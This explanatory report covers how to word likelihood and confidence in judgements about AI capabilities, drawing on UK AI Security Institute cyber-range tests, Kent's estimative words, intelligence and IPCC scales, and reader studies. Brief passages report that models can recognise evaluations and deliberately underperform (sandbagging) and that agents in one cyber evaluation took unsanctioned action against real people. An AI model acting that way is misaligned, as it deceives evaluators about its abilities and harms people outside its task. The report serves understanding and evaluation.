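# Stating confidence in judgements about AI capabilities

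## Why are judgements about AI capabilities uncertain?

People often judge what an AI system can do without having seen it do it. Companies make these judgements before they release a model, government institutes make them after testing one, and intelligence agencies make them about systems in other countries. The conventions for wording them developed in intelligence analysis and climate science, where experts have long had to report on things they could not observe directly.

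One such judgement is whether a given model can break into a company's computer network without human help. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, attack a simulated corporate network, which AISI calls a cyber range. The attack on this range, named The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

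AISI inferred from that score only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalise a model for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

By December AISI had results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

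Even a model with a perfect score on the cyber range might perform differently against a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no cloud services, no real users, and no human or AI security team to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router fault also let the models reach internal systems from the start. On the other hand, the results could understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

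Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had to interpret this evidence for British firms. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks unaided. AISI's 12 out of 12 is a count of events that its staff observed, whereas Haigh's statement is a judgement based on that count and on what the NCSC knows about how British firms run their networks. Someone with the same count but less of that knowledge could reasonably reach a different view.

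### Capability, access, likelihood and confidence

A *capability* is what a system can do under some achievable set-up of prompts, tools, effort and time, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. This includes more than its performance on a test. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. Whatever it would have done with 300 million tokens is also part of its capability, if somebody could afford to run it that way. Safeguards, the controls that normally stop a model from helping with an attack, do not reduce its capability if a determined user could get round them. AISI switched them off for the Zero Energy runs to find out what the models themselves could do.

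An *assessor* is anyone who issues a judgement about what an AI system can do, whether a developer, an outside evaluator, a government institute or an intelligence agency. Assessors differ in *access level*, meaning how much of the system they can examine. Access ranges from none at all, through the system's published outputs and paid use of it, to its weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves) and the developer's own records. AISI often gets access to a model before launch, and it could test both Astra models without their safeguards. A researcher with an ordinary paid account would probably have met refusals, and would have learned more about the safeguards than about the capability.

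*Likelihood* is the probability that a statement is true or an event will occur. Assessors usually express it in words such as "likely", which official scales tie to ranges of percentages. A *confidence level* is not a probability but a rating, usually high, moderate or low, of how sound and stable the basis for a judgement is. Suppose two assessors each put the chance that a model can break into a hardened network at 70 per cent. One has read the transcripts of dozens of test runs, and the other has a single press report. The assessor with the press report should state lower confidence, because one new piece of evidence could easily change that estimate by a large amount.

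### Four reasons why a capability may not be observable

The most obvious reason for uncertainty is that the assessor cannot examine the system. In November 2026 a cyber attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the government has not publicly identified the tools or the methods. An outside analyst can therefore only infer what the tools can do from the damage. An intelligence agency judging a foreign company's unreleased model may have even less evidence.

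A model can also have a capability that a test fails to show. Assessors try to get a system's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) and computing budget. They call this *elicitation*, and doing it poorly produces low scores. AISI found that raising the limit on computing during a test changes both the measured capability and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the capability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. The next month, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported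 that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to its announcement, carried by the Australian news agency AAP. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it.

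In other cases, assessors know which test would settle the question but cannot responsibly run it. To learn whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, they would have to let such a person try, so they use safer tests instead. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two: scientific knowledge tests, on which AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers, and laboratory work in which AI systems help non-experts to succeed. Neither tests the dangerous task itself, so assessors still have to infer whether a model could help with it.

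Cyber attacks pose the same problem, since the decisive test would be an attack on a real company with active defenders. Simulations can also be dangerous. In 2026, during what AISI describes as a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Good simulations also take a lot of work to make. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, although a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra then cost only $168.

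Finally, the system in question may not exist yet. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the cybersecurity test Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. AISI had also revised its estimate of how fast capabilities were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it changed the figure to 4.7 months. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the revised trend.

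Haigh forecast that capabilities comparable to Astra's will likely be available during 2027 in open models, whose weights anyone can download. He based this on AISI's reporting that open models lag the leading ones by 4 to 6 months. His forecast may well prove right, but it assumes that the lag will hold, which the measurements alone do not support. In an earlier comparison of open and closed models, AISI cautioned that the gap it measured did not predict whether future open models would match the more recent jumps in capability.

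### Kent's three kinds of statement

Intelligence analysts faced these difficulties long before there were AI systems to assess. Sherman Kent had worked on the US government's National Intelligence Estimates for almost fourteen years when he published *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on their wording, in 1964. The essay begins with an officer who is reporting on a photo reconnaissance flight and makes three statements about one place on the map.

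The officer first says that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The camera recorded it, and Kent considers this about as close to indisputable fact as anyone can come. The officer then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. The people who work there know whether it is, but the officer has to infer it from circumstantial evidence, such as the military aircraft parked on the field. Kent reckons that this evidence goes about 90 per cent of the way to proving it. Last, the officer says that the country could easily lengthen the runways and sooner or later probably will. There may be nothing to know yet about whether it will, because the country's leaders may not have decided.

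AISI's result of 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is a fact. By contrast, most judgements about existing AI systems concern questions that have an answer the assessor doesn't know. The developer of a closed system may know the answer and keep it private. If a capability did not show in tests, possibly nobody knows whether the system has it, including the developer. In other cases, the answer stays unknown because the test that would settle the question would do too much harm.

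Systems that do not exist yet are like the runway extension in that a developer may not have decided what to train or how much computing power to use. But while a government that decides to lengthen a runway knows roughly what it will get, a developer that has settled every detail of a training run may still be unsure what the finished model will be able to do.

Kent thought that the most important passages of intelligence writing contain more estimates than facts because rivals hide what analysts most want to know. Secrecy explains less of the uncertainty about AI capabilities. AISI had both Astra models, without safeguards, in its own test environment and still could not state as fact what they would do to a defended company.

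Kent observes in a footnote that "could" had served for years as a synonym for "possible", but that writers also used it as a short way of noting a capability. For example, a writer might say that the Soviets could develop a certain radar although there was no evidence that they were doing so. He calls the two uses close but not identical. "This model could shut down a hospital's network" has the same ambiguity. It may mean that the model has the necessary skill, or that there is some chance of the event. For the event to happen, an attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, gain a first foothold, and evade or outpace the hospital's security staff. "Has the capability to" is clearer if the assessor means only the skill.

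### Randomness and ignorance

Some uncertainty comes from chance and some from lack of knowledge. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The outcome of a roll depends on chance, but you also don't know what is on the other three faces, so the probability of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six.

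Both are present in AISI's results. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent (the standard 95 per cent interval, which treats the attempts as independent), and more attempts would narrow that interval. More attempts on The Last Ones would not show how Mythos Preview fares against a security team, because the cyber range does not have one.

### Who acts on these judgements

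Developers act first, deciding before launch whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. An outside assessor with early access can inform that decision. Governments use the same findings for other purposes. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government presents AISI as its source of "independently verified, robust assessment" and tells firms to plan for AI capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel.

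Officials who set export rules, such as those on advanced chips, need to know how far apart countries' AI systems are in capability. For example, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trails the leading closed US models on cyber capability.

Network defenders need less precision than any of these. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours, cut unnecessary exposure to the internet, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh acknowledged that none of these measures was new. A firm can act on "perhaps likely" because the same measures protect it against human attackers, whatever the models can do. A developer considering publishing a model's weights needs a more exact answer, because it cannot recall them if the tests missed something.

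## What do standard probability words mean, and do readers understand them?

Peter Haigh thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest AI models could break into some UK company networks unaided. On the official British probability scale, "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent, but the scale does not define "perhaps likely". Kent listed "perhaps" as a synonym for "possible", which he wanted writers to use only for events whose odds they could not estimate. A firm's security manager might therefore read Haigh's phrase as 60 per cent, as 30 per cent, or as a sign that he preferred not to give odds.

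Governments and scientific bodies have tried to prevent confusion about probability words by publishing scales that tie each word to a range of percentages. In experiments, readers mostly do not interpret the words as the scales define them. They come closer when the writer puts the percentages in the same sentence, though many of their estimates still fall outside the range.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

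In March 1951 the US Office of National Estimates, where Kent worked, reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, probably the report's most important reader, asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

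Kent then put the question to the members of the Board of National Estimates, who had worked over and agreed on the text. One had been thinking of odds of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. They had approved the same sentence and believed that they agreed, though some thought an attack improbable and others thought it highly probable. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered in how many of the earlier ones the members had disagreed in a similar way without noticing.

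With a colleague, Max Foster, he first made a rule about the word "possible". They reserved it for important events about which an analyst could say only that they were neither certain nor impossible, and they banned modifiers such as "serious", "distinct" and "barely". For everything else they wanted a scale. Their first attempt attached odds to eleven different phrases, but they decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. The final version has five bands between certainty and impossibility:

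- Almost certain: 93 per cent, give or take about 6
- Probable: 75 per cent, give or take about 12
- Chances about even: 50 per cent, give or take about 10
- Probably not: 30 per cent, give or take about 10
- Almost certainly not: 7 per cent, give or take about 5

There are small gaps between the bands, so no term covers a probability of 15 per cent, for example. Kent also accepted a growing number of synonyms. "We believe" and "we estimate" counted as "probable", and "we doubt" as "probably not". By this list, an assessor who writes "we believe the model can do this" is giving odds of about three to one, but a reader who had never seen the list would be unlikely to guess that.

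Kent never got the intelligence agencies to adopt the whole scale. He called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense of the odds, and one of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. Kent conceded their very good point that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer encodes it.

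### The 1976 trial of percentages

One agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, eventually printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. It did so after General Daniel Graham, who had once worked under Kent, took charge of them. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the DIA then went further and tried using percentages.

Readers in the Pentagon had complained for years that intelligence reports hid how uncertain the judgements in them were. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, repeatedly objected to vague wording such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency in May 1976, asked why his analysts could not give percentages when weather forecasters did.

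The trial began in January 1976. In selected reports, mostly short Defense Intelligence Notices, analysts used a percentage to give the probability that a judgement was valid and an A, B or C to rate their confidence in the source material. At the end of the trial the DIA asked 750 readers of the Notices what they thought, and 128 replied. Most of them favoured the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the DIA's judgements, but few liked the letters. In July the DIA dropped the letters and started giving a percentage for every major judgement in the Notices.

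The survey measured satisfaction, and the DIA did not test whether readers understood its judgements better than before. The response rate was 17 per cent, and people who liked the percentages may have been more likely to reply. The survey is still some evidence that decision-makers will accept numbers from analysts. In 1978, a government review of intelligence production again found Pentagon readers who praised the numbers.

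The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no document that conclusively explains why it ended, but he thinks the departure of its sponsors was among the main reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had earlier doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty were feasible or useful. There was also little demand outside the Pentagon. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found that most were content with "probably" and "likely", although they knew that people understood the words differently.

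The percentages also had problems. Several analysts in the trial warned that the numbers could suggest more precision than the data, or an analyst's hunch, could support. Don Mathis, who wrote Notices at the time, blamed poor training in some cases and the DIA's failure to track how often its judgements proved right, which left analysts with nothing to calibrate their numbers against. A weather forecaster who says 70 per cent, by contrast, finds out the next day whether it rained and can compare hundreds of such forecasts with the results.

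Percentages occasionally reappeared in later US estimates, including one on the Soviet space programme in 1983. After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, national estimates began to include a text box that explained their vocabulary and ranked the main terms without giving percentages. The box also defined some terms that do not fit on a scale. "Might" meant that analysts could not assess the likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" meant that an event was unlikely but serious enough to mention.

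### Three official scales

US intelligence analysts now follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The third scale comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reproduces it from the guidelines for the IPCC's fourth report.

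| US (ICD 203) | UK (Probability Yardstick) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
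| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: over 66% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: over 99% |

Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 42 per cent. That probability is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK intelligence scale, and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. An official who read only the US wording might be less concerned than one who read only the UK wording. If the US and UK governments tested a model together and each used its own scale, their reports could appear to disagree even if they had agreed on the exact probability.

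The same term can also stand for different probabilities. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent in a US intelligence report but under 10 per cent in an IPCC report.

The British scale has gaps between its bands, for example from 20 to 25 per cent. These gaps matter little to an analyst who rounds to the nearest 5 per cent, because every multiple of five from 5 to 95 except 50 falls in a band. An analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even has no term for it, and must either use a neighbouring band or depart from the scale.

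The IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" means anything over 66 per cent, including 95 per cent, although an author who was that sure would normally write "very likely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that readers may not realise the ranges overlap. Many would probably take "likely" to stop at 90 per cent, where "very likely" begins.

Neither intelligence scale includes 0 or 100 per cent, which suits judgements like Kent's second and third statements, because evidence never proves them outright. The scales differ on very small probabilities. A developer might think there is a 1 in 500 chance that its model could help a novice make a pathogen. The US scale has no term for a probability that small. On the British scale it would be a "remote chance", as would 1 in 20. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" is closer, but it also covers 1 in a million. For a harm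 as serious as a pandemic, the difference between 1 in 500 and 1 in a million could determine whether releasing the model is acceptable, so the developer should give the number.

### How readers interpret the words

Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability words on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also look at the IPCC's table at any time. The other two groups saw percentages next to each word, with one group shown the IPCC's full ranges and the other shown narrower ones.

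When the text gave no percentages, 53 per cent of readers' best estimates of what a probability word meant fell outside the IPCC's range for that word, compared with 41 per cent when it did. Readers tended to interpret the words as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intends. A quarter of them took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as over 90 per cent, to mean less than 70 per cent. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as under 10 per cent, but the median estimate was 33 per cent without percentages in the text and 17 per cent with them.

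The wording of the sentences may have caused some of this error. To test each word equally often, the researchers reworded four sentences, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" ended up as double negatives, such as "it is unlikely that there has not been significant" warming. A reader who lost track of the negatives could know what "unlikely" means and still give a high number. Double negatives cannot explain the results for "very likely", which appeared in straightforward sentences.

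A later, much larger experiment used eight sentences and collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that in every sample the public read the words as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range beside the word brought readings closer to the IPCC's scale and made them more alike across languages. Without the range, translation can add to the problem. *Lost in translation?*, which compared British and Chinese readers, found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did, and also varied more.

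These experiments all used sentences about climate, and people who doubt climate science may discount what the IPCC tells them. Wintle and colleagues therefore ran a similar test with the ICD 203 scale and eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Their 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them Australian. One group saw the probability words alone. A second could click a link to the full table, and a third could hover over the word to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

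The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If a participant thought "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15 per cent, and the official range is 5 to 20 per cent, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span together, an overlap of 53 per cent. The average overlap was 32 per cent for readers who saw the words alone and 66 per cent for those who saw the range in brackets. The link and the hover text made little difference.

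Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalises people for being precise. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 per cent is within the official range of 55 to 80 per cent, but scores only 60 per cent. They reanalysed the data by counting how much of each participant's range lay inside the official one, which seems fairer because an analyst who writes "likely" rarely means the whole range. Scores rose to 51 per cent for the words alone, about 60 per cent each for the link and the hover text, and 82 per cent for the brackets, which scored well above the other formats on both measures.

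Participants who had the range in brackets could simply copy it when the researchers asked what the authors meant, though a striking number did not. A correct answer therefore does not prove that a reader would remember the range a week later or make a better decision with it. The evidence is also limited because few of the participants were officials who read intelligence reports for a living.

Many reports define their probability words only in an appendix or a box near the front, where readers may not look. Wintle and colleagues report that in an earlier online survey by Budescu's group, readers opened a linked table only one time in eight. In their own pilot, only 4 of the 12 people who could have used the hover text noticed it. An assessor who wants readers to know what "likely" means should therefore give the range wherever the word matters.

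Putting the number before the word may also help. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people were more inclined to pick outcomes at or beyond the end of the range, as they were when they saw only the word. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one.

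### Would better definitions help?

Another solution is to change the scales to match what people already think the words mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked several hundred Americans what four of the IPCC's words meant and used the answers to set new boundaries between them. One of their two methods put "very likely" at 75 to 100 per cent and "likely" at 40 to 75 per cent. They then checked the new ranges against the answers of British and Australian readers. At least 40 per cent of the readers' best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with about 26 per cent for the IPCC's own, even though the readers had been able to consult the IPCC's table.

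Part of this gain is automatic, because the new range for "very likely" is two and a half times as wide as the IPCC's and will include more answers whatever people think. The wider range also gives readers less information. An IPCC author who is 95 per cent sure would have to use the same term as one who is 76 per cent sure, unless the author added a number. A "likely" that starts at 40 per cent would also include events that probably will not happen.

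The same researchers found that professionals do not follow the official scales closely either. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well different percentages fitted each phrase. On average, the best fit for "remote chance" was 23 per cent, slightly higher than for "very unlikely", whereas the US scale puts "remote" at 1 to 5 per cent. The analysts also barely distinguished "very likely" from "almost certainly". When the researchers asked 27 British analysts a similar question, most of their answers fitted the US scale better than the one British defence intelligence used at the time. The samples are small, but the results suggest that publishing a scale does little to change how even its intended users understand the words.

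Some analysts may not be trying to follow ICD 203, the ODNI directive that assigns probability bands to terms such as "likely". A former US analyst writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the directive's framework. He says analysts wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without choosing a band. This is one person's recollection, and the directive does require analysts to use the listed terms. If he is right, a reader who looks up "likely" in the directive's table may give the word a more precise meaning than the writer intended.

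He proposes four bands instead of seven because, he argues, nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That overstates the precision the US scale requires, since most of its bands are between 10 and 25 points wide. One of his bands is "possible", at 30 to 50 per cent, which is the use of the word that Kent tried to stop. Fewer bands would be easier to apply but would discard some of what good forecasters know.

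### How language models read the words

The same writer suggests that analysts ask an AI system for an estimate and compare it with their own. When he asked ChatGPT how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was, it answered "possible", a term from his scale. Language models also summarise long reports, so an assessor's "unlikely" may pass through a model before it reaches an official.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how 19 models interpret eleven probability words. They asked each model ten times to turn each word into a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and nearly all gave the expected figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, the models' figures were somewhat higher than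 the human average. The difference was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. Human readers disagree about this word more than most, as some take it to mean close to zero and others about half.

According to the paper's abstract, models overrate negative words such as "unlikely" in particular. The results support this only weakly. The gap was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but this difference was only borderline significant, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The body of the paper calls the finding suggestive.

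In a second test, each model chose a word to describe a given number, then converted the word back into a number in a separate query. On average, GPT-5.5 came within 4.5 points of the original number, while four of the smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than if they had answered "50" every time. The choice of model could therefore matter a great deal to someone using one to convert between percentages and words.

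None of this tests summaries directly. Petridis and colleagues showed the models single words without context, whereas a model summarising a British assessment may have the British scale in front of it. They also didn't test any GPT-6 models. But an assessor can't control which model a reader will use, and a summary that replaces "highly unlikely" with "very unlikely" may look harmless even though the two terms are defined differently. If the original sentence includes the percentage, the model can copy it.

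### The dispute over words and numbers

The main argument for using words is that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence can support. The UK government gives this reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. The argument also applies to many judgements about AI. An assessor may think that a model could probably help with some part of a biological attack, but have no calculation that gives 60 per cent rather than 70.

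But a range solves most of this problem. If the official meaning of "likely" is 55 to 75 per cent, then "likely (55–75%)" claims no more precision than "likely" alone, and it saves the reader from looking the word up. Ho and colleagues recommend giving the word and range together when the evidence does not justify numbers alone, and would let writers narrow the range when they know more. In the Illinois experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones in return, so they seem to notice how much precision the writer is claiming.

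Probability words also make it easier for a group to agree. IPCC authors often differ about a probability, and Budescu and colleagues acknowledge that a vague term can bridge the differences. This is convenient for the authors, but it can hide how much they disagree. The members of Kent's board differed by 60 percentage points and did not know it. Assessors who cannot agree on a number can publish a wider range or let dissenters give their own figure, so that readers know there was a disagreement.

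Readers' lack of objections to probability words is weak evidence that they understand them. When Verma, Howgego and Padma asked IPCC authors about the large international experiment, Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had raised any serious objection. But the State Department's Policy Planning Staff did not object to "serious possibility" either, and the misunderstanding was discovered only because the staff's chairman happened to ask Kent about the phrase.

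A 2011 report by the US National Research Council, which Marchio quotes, warned that without explicit numbers analysts cannot communicate their conclusions clearly or evaluate their accuracy over time. If an assessor says that a model "may" have a capability, no later discovery can show that the statement was wrong. If the assessor instead gives a 20 per cent probability to each of fifty such claims, about ten should turn out to be true.

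Critics reply that people are not very good at producing such numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a research review, reports that intuitive probabilities are poorly calibrated and often overconfident. This is a real weakness, but it comes from the judgement, not from how the assessor expresses it. An overconfident assessor who writes "almost certain" is just as wrong as one who writes "97 per cent", and the error is harder to detect. Mathis's complaint about the DIA is more serious in practice: if nobody records the outcomes, the numbers bring less benefit but still look authoritative.

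Numbers can also be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues note that a reader may take a single figure to mean exactly, about, at least or at most that amount. An assessor can reduce this problem by writing "about 40 per cent" or giving a range.

A vague description of the event is harder to fix. One of the IPCC sentences in the Illinois experiment concerned a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, and Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. They advise authors to define the event as precisely as they can before giving it a probability. Statements about AI capabilities often need the same treatment. Two experts who accept that "there is a 70 per cent chance that this model can break into a hardened network" may still disagree about which networks are hardened, how many attempts the model gets, and whether one success in a hundred would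 count.

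## What does a confidence level add to a probability?

Suppose two assessors agree on which networks count as hardened and what counts as breaking in, and both think a model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on any one attempt. One has watched a thousand attempts and the other ten. The percentage alone does not show this difference, so intelligence agencies and the IPCC ask their writers to add a confidence level, which rates the basis of the judgement.

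A confidence level is most useful when it shows how far the estimate could change and what would change it. The official ratings rarely show this by themselves. "Moderate confidence" may mean that the sources are mediocre, that the subject changes quickly or that the experts disagree, and the reader has to guess which.

### How the US, the UK and the IPCC rate confidence

US analysts must explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Under ODNI's directive ICD 203, their confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on their understanding of the topic.

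The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They cannot write "we have high confidence that the model is unlikely to escape its test environment", because a hurried reader might take "high" to describe the chance of an escape. They have to write that the model is unlikely to escape, then give the confidence level and the reasons for it in another sentence.

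ICD 203 does not explain what separates high confidence from moderate. The UK government has a more explicit method. Its analysts choose the rating with a standard evaluation tool that has three criteria:

- Information base: the information and sources behind the assessment
- Analytical rigour: how the analysts examined that information
- Complexity and volatility: how the subject itself affects the assessment, for example because the situation is changing quickly

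An assessment of an AI system could do well on the first two criteria and badly on the last, because better tools or a new version of the model may make excellent test results out of date within months.

British analysts also write a statement to go with the rating, giving the specific source and effect of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how they could become more confident. For an unreleased foreign model, they might write that their only evidence is the developer's own test scores and that a week's access to the model would help, which is more useful to a policymaker than the word "low".

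*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) bases confidence in a finding on two ratings. Lead authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence increases with both ratings, and authors express it in five steps from very low to very high.

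This confidence scale has no percentages. In the IPCC's fourth report, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so the panel in effect had two probability scales. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), which compares the old and new approaches, one goal of the new guidance was to distinguish the different measures more clearly.

Unlike a single rating, the grid shows the amount of evidence separately from the level of agreement among experts. If experts agree because they have all read the same few papers, an author can report "limited evidence, high agreement". On a scale of low, moderate and high, the same finding might be rated "moderate", which would also describe plentiful evidence that experts interpret differently.

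### How far would the estimate move?

Probability theory can express the difference between the two assessors exactly. Neither knows the model's true success rate, so each assigns probabilities to the possible rates. They commonly do this with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of the successes and failures seen so far. The assessor who has watched ten attempts uses Beta(1,9), and the one who has watched a thousand uses Beta(100,900). Dividing successes by total attempts gives both assessors the same estimate for the next attempt, a 10 per cent chance of success.

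Suppose the model succeeds on the next attempt. Each assessor adds one to the count of successes:

- Beta(1,9): (1 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 18 per cent
- Beta(100,900): (100 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 10.1 per cent

On this reading, confidence describes how far new evidence would move an estimate. A failure would have moved the estimates less, to 9.1 per cent and just under 10 per cent.

The two distributions also lead to different predictions. The first assessor is 90 per cent sure that the true rate lies between about 0.6 and 28 per cent, and the second is equally sure that it lies between 8.5 and 11.6 per cent. Both expect the same risk from a single attempt, but if the attacker makes ten, the chance of at least one success is 53 per cent for the first assessor and 65 per cent for the second.

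The first assessor's figure is lower because they think a success rate near zero is quite possible, in which case ten attempts would probably all fail. But they also put a 7.5 per cent chance on the model succeeding more than a quarter of the time, which the second assessor considers practically impossible. Someone deciding how to defend a network against repeated attacks needs to know which assessor gave the 10 per cent estimate.

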